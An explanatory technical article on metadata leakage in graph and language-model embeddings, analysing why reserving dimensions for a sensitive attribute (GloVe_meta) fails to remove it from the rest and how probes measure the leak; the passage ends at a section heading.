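# Metadata leakage in learned embeddings: why reserving dimensions does not isolate a sensitive attribute, and how to measure what remains

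## Embeddings, sensitive attributes and why leaving the attribute out is not enough

An embedding is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model learns as a representation of an item, such as a person, website, word or image. Similar items get similar lists, so software can search, group and recommend items by doing arithmetic on the numbers. The list is called a vector, and each position in it is a dimension.

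A sensitive attribute is a property of an item, such as a blogger's politics or a patient's race, that people who use the item's embedding should not be able to recover. Leaving the attribute out of the training data often fails to hide it, because other things in the data, such as who links to whom or which words a doctor chooses, correlate with it, and the embeddings pick up those correlations during training. A more careful precaution is to reserve a few dimensions for the attribute and discard them after training. Palowitch and Perozzi (2019) tried this on a network in *MONET* and found that most of the information was still in the remaining dimensions. They named this problem metadata leakage, where metadata is the usual word for what is known about an item in a network besides its links.

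### Learning vectors from random walks

A graph is a set of items (the nodes) with links between some of them. Blogs and their hyperlinks form a graph, as do people and their friendships. Many methods for embedding a graph borrow from word embeddings, where training adjusts the word vectors until words that often occur close together have a large dot product. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, the dot product of (2, 1) and (3, 0) is 6, while that of (2, 1) and (−3, 0) is −6.

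A graph has no sentences, so DeepWalk, a popular graph-embedding method, makes some. The procedure, which many later methods share in outline, goes like this:

1. Start at a node, follow one of its links at random, follow a random link from there, and carry on for a set number of steps. Do this many times, from every node.
2. Treat each walk as a sentence. Count how often nodes *i* and *j* turn up within a few steps of each other, perhaps giving closer pairs more weight. This is the co-occurrence count, C_ij.
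3. Give every node a vector of random numbers, then adjust the numbers little by little until nodes that co-occur often have large dot products.

Methods differ in how they do the third step. Palowitch and Perozzi mostly work with GloVe, originally a word-embedding model, which aims for

log C_ij ≈ a_i + b_j + U_i · V_j

Here a_i and b_j are scalars that account for how common each node is overall. Each node has two vectors, U for when it is at the centre of the window and V for when it is another node's neighbour. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, with a weight that depends on the count. The two vectors are usually added together after training.

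Links are the only input to all this. Nobody supplies the age, income or politics of a node.

### Homophily

Politics enters the embeddings through homophily, the tendency of items that share an attribute to link to each other. Sociologists have found homophily by age, gender, class and many other attributes, and it is very strong among political blogs. *The Political Blogosphere and the 2004 U.S. Election* (Adamic and Glance, 2005) found that 91% of links in a February 2005 snapshot of American political blogs stayed within the liberal or the conservative camp.

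If, as a simplification, every step of a random walk has a 91% chance of staying in the same camp, the walk is on the side where it began 84% of the time after two steps (0.91 × 0.91 for staying put twice, plus 0.09 × 0.09 for crossing over and coming back) and 69% of the time after five. Liberal blogs therefore co-occur mostly with liberal blogs and conservative ones with conservative ones, and the vectors have to reproduce that pattern. A very efficient way to do so is to have one dimension that effectively serves as a party label, positive for liberal blogs and negative for conservative ones. Two numbers with the same sign have a positive product, which raises the dot product within a camp, and opposite signs lower it across camps.

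In practice, the label is rarely encoded in a single dimension. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so nothing in the training ties party to dimension 3 rather than to a blend of dimensions 1 to 16. Anyone who wants to delete party from a finished embedding first has to find which combination of dimensions encodes it.

Palowitch and Perozzi conclude that if links correlate with a sensitive attribute, any algorithm that does not explicitly model and remove the correlation will be biased by it. The claim is sweeping, but it is hard to see how a method designed solely to reproduce co-occurrences could avoid this bias.

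### Probes and chance level

To find out whether an embedding carries an attribute, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts the attribute from frozen (unchanging) vectors. They fit the probe on items whose attribute they know and score it on items they held back. If the probe beats guessing, the embedding leaks the attribute. The literature calls the probe an attacker when it stands in for somebody who wants to learn the attribute.

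A linear probe, usually logistic regression, compares a weighted sum of the embedding's dimensions with a threshold. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network or a kernel classifier, can also use interactions between dimensions. For example, an embedding might have two dimensions, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. If the signs always match for liberal blogs and always differ for conservative ones, neither dimension alone predicts a blog's group, because each is positive for half of either group. A weighted sum with a threshold can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while the product of the two values classifies all four. Leakage that a linear probe can exploit is called linear leakage, and leakage that requires a more flexible probe is called nonlinear leakage.

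A probe's score has to be compared with chance, the score that guessing would get. Suppose that 80 of 100 blogs are liberal and 20 are conservative. A worthless probe that labels every blog "liberal" has an accuracy of 80%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy within each group. The worthless probe classifies 100% of the liberal blogs correctly and 0% of the conservative ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, which is chance. A probe that correctly classifies 60 of the 80 liberal blogs (75%) and 14 of the 20 conservative ones (70%) has a lower accuracy than the worthless probe, 74%, but a higher balanced accuracy, 72.5%.

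Another common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require a threshold. Most probes output a score, which in this case is how conservative a blog looks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen conservative blog scores higher than a randomly chosen liberal one. The 100 blogs form 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one conservative and one liberal blog. If the conservative blog scores higher in 1,280 of them, the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.50 regardless of group sizes.

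When groups are equal in size, chance accuracy is one divided by the number of groups. An accuracy of 0.32 is therefore below chance for two parties (0.50) but well above chance for five categories (0.20).

### Who could exploit a leak

An attacker can exploit a leak with the vectors and some labelled examples, without the original data. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, note that organisations often guard a document closely but store, log or index vectors computed from it under looser rules. A service provider, analyst or auditor may then hold the vectors without permission to read the text. The attacker may also need only a few labelled examples. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, used embeddings to identify who wrote a sentence after training on 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author.

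Political affiliation is easy to label because many people state it publicly. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found 3,511 Debate.org users who gave their party as Republican or Democrat, and sampled about 2,000 Reddit users who were popular in one of two partisan forums. They then had two language models, GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, infer each user's side from their writing. The models worked from the text itself rather than from exported vectors, but the study is a good measure of how much politics is present in text that is not about politics.

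The measure was macro F1, which weighs both parties equally and is about 0.5 for guessing. On Reddit discussions of general topics, GPT-4o scored 0.606 from a user's comments in a single forum. Combining its most confident answers for each user raised the score to 0.799. The corresponding figure for Debate.org was 0.685. Posts about religion on Debate.org were nearly as informative (0.742) as posts about politics (0.750), while posts about sports, music and films were less so. Accuracy remained strong after filtering out texts with explicit political content. The Reddit users were committed partisans, so they were probably easier to classify than most people, but both models are old and newer ones may well do better. The rise from 0.606 to 0.799 is the most relevant result for embeddings, because a vector can also combine many faint cues that reveal little individually.

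Lee and colleagues worry about political micro-targeting, in which campaigns use personal data to tailor messages to narrow groups of voters, and cite the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal. Article 9 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) treats personal data revealing political opinions as a special category and prohibits processing them unless an exception, such as the person's explicit consent, applies.

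### A case from hospital records

Liu and colleagues tested how much of a sensitive attribute remains in vectors that a working system might export. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to write the part of a hospital discharge summary that describes the patient's stay, using de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The prompt contained the clinical note and an instruction, but not the race field from the patient's record.

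As a language model processes a prompt, it computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). The study compared two ways of reducing these to a single vector. One keeps only the last token's vector, which a system might log for monitoring. The other averages the vectors of all the tokens, as systems often do for search, to produce the mean-pooled vector. The researchers trained probes on 20,000 notes, split equally among five recorded race categories, so chance was 0.20. They tested the probes on 2,500 notes from other patients. They ran a separate test for recorded gender with two equal groups, so chance was 0.50.

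They also tried to remove the attribute. During fine-tuning, a small classifier predicted it from the last-token vector, while the training pushed the model in whatever direction made that classifier worse. These are the accuracies of the linear probe:

| Attribute and training | Chance | Last-token vector | Mean-pooled vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, no removal | 0.20 | 0.230 | about 0.32 |
| Race, removal aimed at last token | 0.20 | 0.203 | about 0.32 |
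| Gender, no removal | 0.50 | 0.769 | 0.997 |
| Gender, removal aimed at last token | 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.995 |

An accuracy of 0.32 means being right about one time in three, where guessing would be right one time in five. That is too weak to establish much about any single patient, but it would let someone sort a large database by likely race noticeably better than at random. The last-token leak for race was small to begin with, and after the removal the 95% interval for accuracy (0.188 to 0.219) included chance. This success was fragile, because a neural-network probe's accuracy was 0.206 at the chosen point in training but back up to 0.228 after another 800 steps. Even when the removal targeted the mean-pooled vector, the best version still gave an accuracy of 0.308 on the validation data.

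The probe was probably recovering gender from explicit statements in the text, which makes the gender figures less surprising. The corpus keeps only notes with a "Sex" section, and clinical prose is full of pronouns. Race is the more instructive case. Explicit racial terms appeared in under 1% of the summaries the models generated, yet a simple word-count classifier trained on reference summaries from the hospital's records identified race with an accuracy of 0.328 and an AUROC of 0.657. The clinical narrative therefore contains correlates of race before any model processes it. Liu and colleagues suggest that averaging over the prompt combines cues scattered across many tokens, which would explain why the mean-pooled vector leaks more. Their probes show what is recoverable, but not whether the model uses race in writing its summaries.

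Instructing the model to stay neutral about demographics, without fine-tuning it, did not help. The linear probe still scored 0.234 on the last-token vector.

### Giving the attribute its own dimensions

One could also remove the correlates from the data, but they often make up most of it. For example, removing every link between blogs of the same party would delete about nine in ten links and leave little to embed.

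Palowitch and Perozzi instead give the model the party labels. They reserve a few dimensions, computed from those labels alone, and train them together with the rest. They reason that the reserved dimensions can account for the effect of party on who links to whom, so the remaining dimensions should not have to encode it. Anyone who needs vectors without party then discards the reserved dimensions.

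## How a model reserves dimensions for an attribute

Palowitch and Perozzi built GloVe_meta, their model with reserved dimensions, by adding one term to the GloVe loss, the quantity that training minimises. They described it in 2019 and published it in *Debiasing Graph Representations via Metadata-Orthogonal Training* (2020).

### The plain GloVe loss

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) learns word embeddings by fitting a_i + b_j + U_i · V_j to the logarithm of each co-occurrence count. It uses the logarithm because ratios of co-occurrence probabilities separate meanings better than the probabilities themselves do. In the paper's corpus, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" was about 12 times as likely to appear near "steam" as near "ice". For "water", which goes with both, the ratio was close to 1.

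They wanted differences between vectors to encode these ratios. An exponential turns differences into ratios, so the dot product of two vectors has to equal the logarithm of a probability. For nodes *i* and *j*, that is log C_ij minus the logarithm of node *i*'s total count. The total is the same whatever *j* is, so the scalar a_i can absorb it, and a matching b_j keeps the two roles symmetrical. The loss adds up the squared errors over all pairs:

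L_GloVe = Σ_ij f(C_ij) (a_i + b_j + U_i · V_j − log C_ij)²

The weight f(C) limits the influence of rare pairs, whose counts are noisy. For word embeddings, Pennington and colleagues set it to (C/100)^0.75 when the count is below 100 and to 1 otherwise. A pair that co-occurs once gets a weight of about 0.03, and a pair that never co-occurs gets zero.

Brochier, Guille and Velcin (2019), in *Global Vectors for Node Representations*, applied GloVe to networks. Whenever a walk reaches node *j* *q* steps from node *i*, with *q* within a set limit, they add 1/*q* to C_ij, so closer nodes count for more. They considered it a weakness that GloVe gives zero weight to pairs that never co-occur, and designed a variant that also trains on a sample of those pairs. Palowitch and Perozzi kept the original loss. Two blogs from opposite camps that never appear close together on a walk therefore contribute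 nothing to the loss, and the model has to learn the distance between the camps from cross-party pairs that co-occur only rarely.

### Adding the attribute

GloVe_meta takes the attribute as an input, in a matrix M with one row per node. For party, M can have two columns, with the row (1, 0) for a liberal blog and (0, 1) for a conservative one. Whoever trains the model therefore has to hold the sensitive labels, and European Union law restricts holding such labels for political opinions.

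From M, the model computes two more sets of vectors:

X = M T1 and Y = M T2

X is paired with the centre vectors U, and Y with the neighbour vectors V. T1 and T2 are weight matrices learned along with U, V and the scalars. Palowitch and Perozzi call X and Y the metadata embeddings, and U and V the topology embeddings.

Multiplying the row (1, 0) by T1 gives T1's first row. Blogs of the same party therefore have identical X vectors, and the same goes for Y. The reserved dimensions can't encode anything about a blog except its party.

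U and V have no such restriction, because each blog has its own U_i and V_i and training can set every entry freely. The blog experiment used 1,107 blogs, 16 remaining dimensions and 2 reserved ones, so U and V together had 35,424 adjustable numbers, while T1 and T2 had eight.

The new loss is

L_GloVe_meta = Σ_ij f(C_ij) (a_i + b_j + U_i · V_j + X_i · Y_j − log C_ij)²

The model now fits the sum of the two dot products to the log co-occurrence, after allowing for the scalars. Adding them makes sense because, if sharing a party multiplies the co-occurrence of two blogs by some factor, it adds a constant to the logarithm.

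The model then joins U_i to X_i and V_j to Y_j, end to end. The dot product of the joined vectors [U_i, X_i] and [V_j, Y_j] is U_i · V_j + X_i · Y_j, so GloVe_meta is ordinary GloVe with longer vectors, in which a few entries depend only on the metadata.

Adding the centre and neighbour vectors after training gives W = U + V for the remaining dimensions and Z = X + Y for the reserved ones. Pennington and colleagues found that this addition typically improves performance a little. A node's finished embedding is [W_i, Z_i], which for a blog is 18 numbers. A user who wants vectors without party deletes the two numbers in Z_i and keeps the 16 in W_i.

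The same partition works with other embedding methods. For DeepWalk, whose loss also depends on dot products between nodes, Palowitch and Perozzi again add X_i · Y_j to U_i · V_j.

### Two requirements, and why one was expected to help the other

Palowitch and Perozzi set two requirements for handling a sensitive attribute, which they label D1 and D2:

- D1: The model represents the attribute's influence on the network in its own part of the embedding, which users can interpret separately and remove if they wish.
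- D2: The model removes bias from the remaining dimensions, with a provable guarantee on how much is left.

The paper defines bias as linear correlation with the attribute, so an embedding can satisfy D2 and still have nonlinear leakage. The paper acknowledges that methods aimed at full statistical independence might remove some bias that its own approach ignores.

In their assessment, earlier graph embeddings that used metadata did not address D2, and most did not fully meet D1 either. The closest earlier method trained embeddings for recommender systems against an adversary that tried to predict the attribute, but it had no strong guarantee. GloVe_meta meets D1 by construction. It offers no guarantee about the remaining dimensions, so it does not meet D2.

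One could still reasonably hope that meeting D1 would do much to meet D2. The error on a pair, e_ij, is the expression inside the brackets of the loss. Each training step changes U_i by an amount proportional to −f(C_ij) e_ij V_j. If X_i · Y_j already accounts for the effect of party, the errors no longer vary with party, and these steps stop adding information about party to U. Statisticians rely on similar reasoning when they add a control variable to a regression.

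An invented example shows what the reserved dimensions and the other dimensions are each meant to capture. Suppose two pairs of blogs are equally close in everything except politics. The first pair has two liberal blogs and a co-occurrence count of about 20, which has a natural logarithm of 3.0. The second has one liberal and one conservative blog and a count of about 7.4, which has a natural logarithm of 2.0. If a_i + b_j is 1.6 for both pairs, the dot products must contribute 1.4 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second.

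| Model | Same-party pair | Cross-party pair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GloVe: U · V | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| GloVe_meta as intended: X · Y + U · V | 0.5 + 0.9 | −0.5 + 0.9 |
| GloVe_meta, another perfect fit: X · Y + U · V | 0.1 + 1.3 | −0.1 + 0.5 |

In plain GloVe, U · V has to differ between the pairs, so the vectors must encode party. In the intended solution, the reserved dimensions account for the whole difference, and U · V is 0.9 for both pairs. Palowitch and Perozzi found that in practice the reserved dimensions account for only part of it.

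In the bottom row of the table, the reserved dimensions supply only a fifth of the party effect and the remaining dimensions supply the rest, yet the fit is just as good. The loss allows this because it depends only on the sum of the two dot products.

### Reading what the reserved dimensions have learned

The reserved part of the model is small enough to inspect directly. Substituting the definitions of X and Y gives

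X_i · Y_j = M_i^T T1 T2^T M_j

where M_i is the metadata of node *i* written as a column, and the superscript T means swapping rows and columns. All the learned weights are in the matrix T1 T2^T, which has one row and one column for each column of M. For party it is a two-by-two matrix. Each entry is the amount that the reserved dimensions add to the predicted log co-occurrence for one combination of parties.

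In the intended solution above, and assuming that conservative pairs behave like liberal ones, the matrix would be:

| Centre blog | Liberal neighbour | Conservative neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Conservative | −0.5 | 0.5 |

An entry of 0.5 multiplies the predicted count by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and an entry of −0.5 multiplies it by about 0.61. The model therefore predicts a count 2.7 times as high for a same-party pair as for an otherwise identical cross-party pair, which matches the counts of 20 and 7.4. The matrix that Palowitch and Perozzi measured for the political blogs has the same pattern of signs.

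T1 and T2 are meaningful only as a product. With a single reserved dimension, the weights (0.5, −0.5) in T1 and (1, −1) in T2 produce the matrix above. Flipping every sign in both produces the same matrix but reverses the sign of each blog's reserved number.

The data determine only the contrast between the same-party and cross-party entries, which averages 1.0 in this example, and not the individual entries. Adding 0.2 to both entries in the liberal row and subtracting 0.2 from a_i for every liberal blog would leave all the predictions unchanged.

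Palowitch and Perozzi use the matrix to measure how much of the attribute's effect the model has captured, but it measures only what the reserved dimensions have captured. Small entries can mean that the attribute has little effect, or that the remaining dimensions have absorbed most of it. In the bottom row of the earlier table, the entries would be 0.1 and −0.1, and someone who saw only this matrix might conclude that party hardly affects who links to whom. Comparing the matrices of two models trained on the same network helps distinguish the two explanations, since the true effect of party is the same for both models.

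### What pushes the attribute out of the remaining dimensions

Some models with reserved dimensions also add a penalty on dependence or block gradients to keep the attribute out of the remaining dimensions. GloVe_meta does neither, so it reserves dimensions for the attribute but does nothing to remove it from the rest.

GloVe_meta trains U and V only to help match the co-occurrences, and encoding party in them does not increase its loss. Reserving dimensions gives the model a place to store the attribute, but does not stop it from also storing the attribute in the other dimensions.

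A penalty is an extra term in the loss that grows as the remaining dimensions become more dependent on the attribute. *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) reserves one dimension of GloVe's word vectors for gender, and penalises any lean towards one gender in the other dimensions of words that are neutral by definition, such as "doctor". *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) penalises a measure of dependence that can also detect nonlinear relationships, and its model learns during training which dimensions to reserve. It too describes the reserved dimensions as a "destination" for sensitive information, but it combines them with the penalty. Any penalty competes with the rest of the loss, so training may leave some dependence in place if removing it would reduce accuracy too much.

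Blocking gradients prevents certain training updates from reaching the remaining dimensions. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets chosen examples update only a designated part of a neural network, although in a test on handwritten digits this did not produce a clean split without an added penalty. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), whenever the researchers detect an example of unintended behaviour, they block its update to the parameters they want to keep and double its update to the others.

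Blocking whole examples suits an attribute that only some examples have. Every blog in the political network has a party, so blocking every example with the attribute would leave nothing to train the remaining dimensions on. Palowitch and Perozzi's orthogonal training instead blocks only the part of each update that would align the remaining dimensions with the reserved ones.

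## Why the attribute also enters the remaining dimensions

GloVe_meta leaves information about party in the remaining dimensions for at least four reasons. The first two follow from the mathematics of the model. Its loss is the same whichever block of dimensions carries the attribute, and training amplifies any chance overlap between the remaining dimensions and party. The evidence that the other two cause leakage is indirect. The reserved values are identical for every blog in a party, so they cannot represent differences within it. GloVe also learns nothing from pairs of blogs that never co-occur, many of which probably come from opposite parties.

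### The loss depends only on a sum

Many divisions of the party effect between the two blocks fit the data equally well. To see which one training picks, it helps to shrink the model to one number per block. Let *a* be the strength of the attribute in the remaining dimensions and *b* its strength in the reserved ones (neither has anything to do with the scalars a_i and b_j). Two items that share the attribute then have a combined dot product of a² + b². If the data call for a value of *c*, the loss is

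L = (c − a² − b²)²

With c = 1, the loss is zero everywhere on the circle a² + b² = 1. The leaked share of the signal is a², which ranges from 0, when a is 0, to 1, when b is 0 and the reserved block is empty.

Gradient descent moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Writing *e* for the error c − a² − b² and η for the step size, one step is

a ← a(1 + 4ηe) and b ← b(1 + 4ηe)

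Each step multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so the ratio a/b never changes. If the steps are small enough for training to settle, the random starting values decide the outcome:

| Start (a, b) | End (a, b) | Share of the signal that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.71, 0.71) | 50% |
| (0.1, 0.2) | (0.45, 0.89) | 20% |
| (0.2, 0.1) | (0.89, 0.45) | 80% |

Rotating the point (a, b) around the origin leaves the loss unchanged, so training moves the point straight outwards until it reaches the circle, and the ratio a/b stays constant. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, study such conserved quantities in general. Their simplest example is a model that multiplies its input by u × v, for which u² − v² keeps its starting value whatever the data, provided the training steps are infinitely small. With ordinary steps, most such quantities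 are conserved only approximately, but a/b is conserved exactly.

GloVe_meta has separate centre and neighbour vectors, so its one-number version predicts uv + xy instead of a² + b². The result carries over because each step multiplies u + v and x + y by the same factor, and the finished embedding contains these sums.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, would not help either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that weight decay makes differences like u² − v² decay to zero exponentially in a broad class of models. But it shrinks *a* and *b* by the same factor, so their ratio does not change.

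### Why the example does not give the size of the leak

The two-number example shows why the split is arbitrary, but we can't use it to predict how much a real model leaks, because the two blocks of a real model learn at different speeds.

Suppose that each blog's remaining number is *a* times its party (+1 or −1), its reserved number is *b* times its party, and all pairs have equal weight. Each blog has its own copy of *a*, which is updated only by pairs that include that blog, while all *n* blogs share *b*, which is updated by every pair. The gradients then make *b* grow *n* times as fast as *a* in percentage terms. With the 1,107 blogs of the political network and both values starting at 0.1, *b* would account for almost the whole effect before *a* had changed noticeably, and only about 1% of the signal would leak.

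Palowitch and Perozzi, however, trained their GloVe models with AdaGrad instead of plain gradient descent. AdaGrad divides each parameter's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. Multiplying all of a parameter's gradients by 1,107 therefore leaves its steps unchanged, so the shared weight loses most of its advantage. AdaGrad also evens out unequal starts. At their learning rate of 0.05, the two-number example started at (0.1, 0.2) leaks a little under half of the signal, instead of a fifth.

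Training in small batches restores some of the reserved block's advantage, because any one blog is missing from most batches of 100 pairs. By this reasoning, the choice of optimiser could matter a great deal, but the experiments used AdaGrad for every GloVe model, so they do not show how much.

### The same ambiguity in network statistics

Statisticians who model networks have run into the same problem. Ma and Ma (2017), in *Exploration of Large Networks with Covariates*, model the log-odds of a link between nodes *i* and *j* as

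α_i + α_j + sX_ij + z_i · z_j

where X_ij is something known about the pair, *s* is the strength of its effect and each z is a free vector with *k* dimensions. *Local Information for Global Network Estimation in Latent Space Models* (2025) uses a model of the same form and gives a shared political party as an example of X. The term sX_ij plays the part of the reserved dimensions, and z_i · z_j that of the remaining ones.

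To guarantee that *s* can be estimated, Ma and Ma require the stable rank of X to be at least a large constant times *k*. Stable rank is roughly the number of separate patterns in a table of numbers (formally, the sum of its squared entries divided by the square of its largest singular value). They consider some such requirement necessary, because otherwise the effect of X "could be absorbed into the latent component". Party falls far short of the requirement. If X is 1 for pairs in the same party and 0 for other pairs, and the parties are equal in size, its stable rank is about 2, but with 16 free dimensions it would need to be at least a large multiple of 16.

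Taylor, Keller and Fosdick (2023), in *Restricted Regression in Networks*, describe a simpler version of this problem, which they call network confounding. Their models give each node a free additive effect. Some choice of those effects can reproduce any known node property exactly, so the data can't determine how much to attribute to the property and how much to the free effects. The comparison between reserved dimensions and a control variable fails here, because in an ordinary regression no other term can reproduce the control. Taylor and colleagues force the free effects to be orthogonal to the known properties, much as orthogonal training does with embeddings. In their simulations, this improved the estimates but didn't remove the problem entirely.

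### The theorem of Palowitch and Perozzi

Palowitch and Perozzi prove a theorem about how a single training update changes the metadata leakage score, ‖Z^T W‖²_F. The score is the sum of the squared entries of Z^T W, and it is zero only when every reserved dimension is orthogonal to every remaining one. The theorem uses a simplified GloVe_meta in which each node i has one vector in each block, W_i and Z_i, where Z = MT. The model's prediction for nodes i and j is a_i + a_j + W_i · W_j + Z_i · Z_j.

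The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Apart from a constant θ, the logarithm of every co-occurrence count depends only on the attribute: log C_ij = θ + M_i^T Σ_B M_j. The matrix Σ_B is the attribute's true effect. Its counterpart Σ_T = TT^T is the effect that the reserved dimensions have learned so far.
- The metadata and the remaining vectors both average zero over the nodes. For party, this holds if the camps are equal in size and the labels are +1 and −1.
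- The remaining dimensions are uncorrelated with each other and all have the same variance, σ_W.
- The average of M_i W_i^T over the nodes is a matrix β. It measures how far the remaining dimensions already line up with the attribute. With party labels of +1 and −1, β is half the difference between the average vectors of the two camps.

The proof has four steps.

**1. The update.** Training draws a random pair (i, j) and changes W_i by e_ij W_j, where the error is

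e_ij = θ + M_i^T (Σ_B − Σ_T) M_j − W_i · W_j − a_i − a_j

It changes W_j by e_ij W_i in the same way. The proof effectively sets the GloVe weight and the learning rate to 1, and it omits a factor of 2 from the derivative.

**2. The average effect on one node.** The change in Z^T W that comes from node *i* is Z_i times the change in W_i, and Z_i is T^T M_i. If *i* and *j* are independent, the average of each term is a product of separate averages. The terms with θ, a_i and a_j vanish, because each contains either the average of W_j or the average of M_i, and both are zero. The term with Σ_B − Σ_T becomes T^T Σ_M (Σ_B − Σ_T) β, where Σ_M is the average of M_i M_i^T. The term with W_i · W_j becomes −σ_W T^T β. Together they give

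T^T [Σ_M (Σ_B − Σ_T) − σ_W I] β

where I is the identity matrix.

**3. The total.** Node *j* contributes the same amount, which doubles the change. Before the update, Z^T W was already n T^T β, since β is an average over *n* nodes. Adding the two, and writing W′ for the updated vectors, gives

E[Z^T W′] = 2 T^T [Σ_M (Σ_B − Σ_T) + (n/2 − σ_W) I] β

**4. From the average to the score.** By Jensen's inequality, the average of a square is at least the square of the average. The expected score after the update is therefore at least

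4 ‖T^T [Σ_M (Σ_B − Σ_T) + (n/2 − σ_W) I] β‖²_F

The published theorem has *n* where the version here has n/2, and 2 where the version here has 4. The paper takes a factor of 2 outside the brackets without halving *n*. Then, in the last line, it fails to square the 2 to get 4. For a large network, the published bound is about 2n²‖T^T β‖², while the expected score is about n²‖T^T β‖², so the inequality fails as printed.

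Palowitch and Perozzi state in their corollary that the expected score grows at least in proportion to *n*. This still follows from the corrected bound.

### How training amplifies a chance overlap

The most informative term in the theorem is Σ_M (Σ_B − Σ_T) β. The difference Σ_B − Σ_T is the part of the party effect that the reserved dimensions have not yet learned. While this difference is large, the model's errors correlate with party, and each update increases any overlap with party that the remaining dimensions already have.

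Suppose 1,000 blogs have party labels of +1 or −1, and the true effect is 0.5, meaning that log co-occurrence is 0.5 higher for a same-party pair and 0.5 lower for a cross-party pair. All the parameters start at small random values with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so σ_W and Σ_T are both about 0.01. The average liberal and conservative vectors will differ slightly by chance, which makes a typical entry of β about 0.003.

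The expression in brackets in step 2 is 0.5 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.48. Two nodes change at each update, so one update multiplies β by about 1 + 2 × 0.48/1,000, or 1.00096. If nothing else changed, the overlap would double after about 720 updates. The network has almost half a million pairs to draw from, so even with a learning rate of 0.05 there is time for the overlap to double many times.

The reserved dimensions are also learning. As Σ_T approaches Σ_B, the amplifying term shrinks, and it reaches zero when the reserved block has learned the whole effect. The term −σ_W β acts in the opposite direction throughout and slowly reduces the overlap. In this example, growth stops once Σ_T + σ_W equals Σ_B. With a single remaining dimension that contains only party, σ_W is a², so this is the condition a² + b² = c from the two-number example. In both the theorem and the example, the two blocks grow until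 together they explain the effect, and training then gives no pressure for either to lose what it has learned.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers a single update, with T and β fixed at their current values. It does not describe how they change during training, so it does not establish how much a finished embedding leaks.

The term in *n*, which dominates the bound, is the overlap that existed before the update. If β is zero, so is the bound. Read strictly, the theorem means that a single step will not remove an existing overlap between the blocks. Palowitch and Perozzi answer that T and β are random perturbations under reasonable initialisations, so some overlap will exist at the start. That is true, but it makes their corollary weaker than it sounds. When the vectors are independent of party, the entries of β shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and n²‖T^T β‖² still grows in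 proportion to *n*. Vectors with no usable information about party therefore also satisfy the corollary. In the blog experiment, random vectors had a leakage score of 283.

A leak of constant strength would leave β the same size however many nodes there were, and the score would grow with n². Growth in proportion to *n* is what chance alone produces. (In the 2019 version by Palowitch and Perozzi, the corollary has the rate n‖T^T β‖², which for a chance overlap does not grow at all.)

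The theorem's assumptions also fit real networks poorly. Treating *i* and *j* as independent is reasonable if every pair of nodes co-occurs, as the formula for log C_ij implies. But GloVe trains only on pairs that co-occur, and under homophily the two nodes in such a pair tend to belong to the same party. The theorem also assumes that co-occurrence depends only on the attribute, which leaves no other structure for the remaining dimensions to learn.

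Palowitch and Perozzi use the corollary to argue that reserving dimensions is not enough to prevent leakage. Their conclusion is right, but the amplifying term and their experiments are better evidence for it than the growth with *n*.

### Differences within a party

The reserved dimensions depend only on the party label, so they can add only one value for each combination of parties, no matter how many reserved dimensions there are.

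Real blogs differ in how partisan they are. Suppose that half the blogs in each camp are strongly partisan, with a strength of 0.9, and half are moderate, with a strength of 0.3. Let the effect of party on a pair's log co-occurrence be the product of the two strengths, positive within a party and negative across parties. The best that the reserved dimensions can do is to fit the average, 0.36:

| Pair within one party | True effect | Reserved dimensions | Left over |
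|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong partisans | +0.81 | +0.36 | +0.45 |
| A strong partisan and a moderate | +0.27 | +0.36 | −0.09 |
| Two moderates | +0.09 | +0.36 | −0.27 |

For cross-party pairs, every sign is reversed. Two strong partisans have 0.45 left over if they are in the same party and −0.45 if they are not. This leftover still depends on party, so the remaining dimensions can lower the loss by learning it. The single dimension that best fits these leftovers would place strongly liberal blogs far out on one side, strongly conservative blogs far out on the other, and moderates near the middle.

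Here the leaky solution fits better than one without leakage, so a better optimiser would not remove the leak. In the two-number example, a solution without leakage was as good as any other, but training did not find it.

The political blogs have this kind of structure. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) describes an algorithm that first split the network into two communities, which matched the party labels for 95% of blogs, and then found further communities inside them. Two of the models fitted in *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* (2017) divide the blogs into 23 and 42 groups, with the party split only at the top of the hierarchy. *Stochastic Block Smooth Graphon Model* (2022) reports that each camp also has a core and a periphery. *Hybrid of node and link communities for graphon estimation* (2024)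 reports that both camps contain subgroups that are cited by blogs across the political spectrum and act as bridges. These subgroups are the closest match to the moderates in the example.

Finer groups can reveal party even without differences in partisanship. If a group exists only among liberals, a dimension that picks out its members also picks out liberals, and sometimes only a nonlinear probe can detect this.

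None of these studies trained an embedding with reserved dimensions, so they don't directly show that this structure carries party into the remaining dimensions of GloVe_meta. That is still a fairly safe inference, because the model can store the structure only in those dimensions. How much of the measured leak the structure accounts for is unknown.

### Pairs that never co-occur

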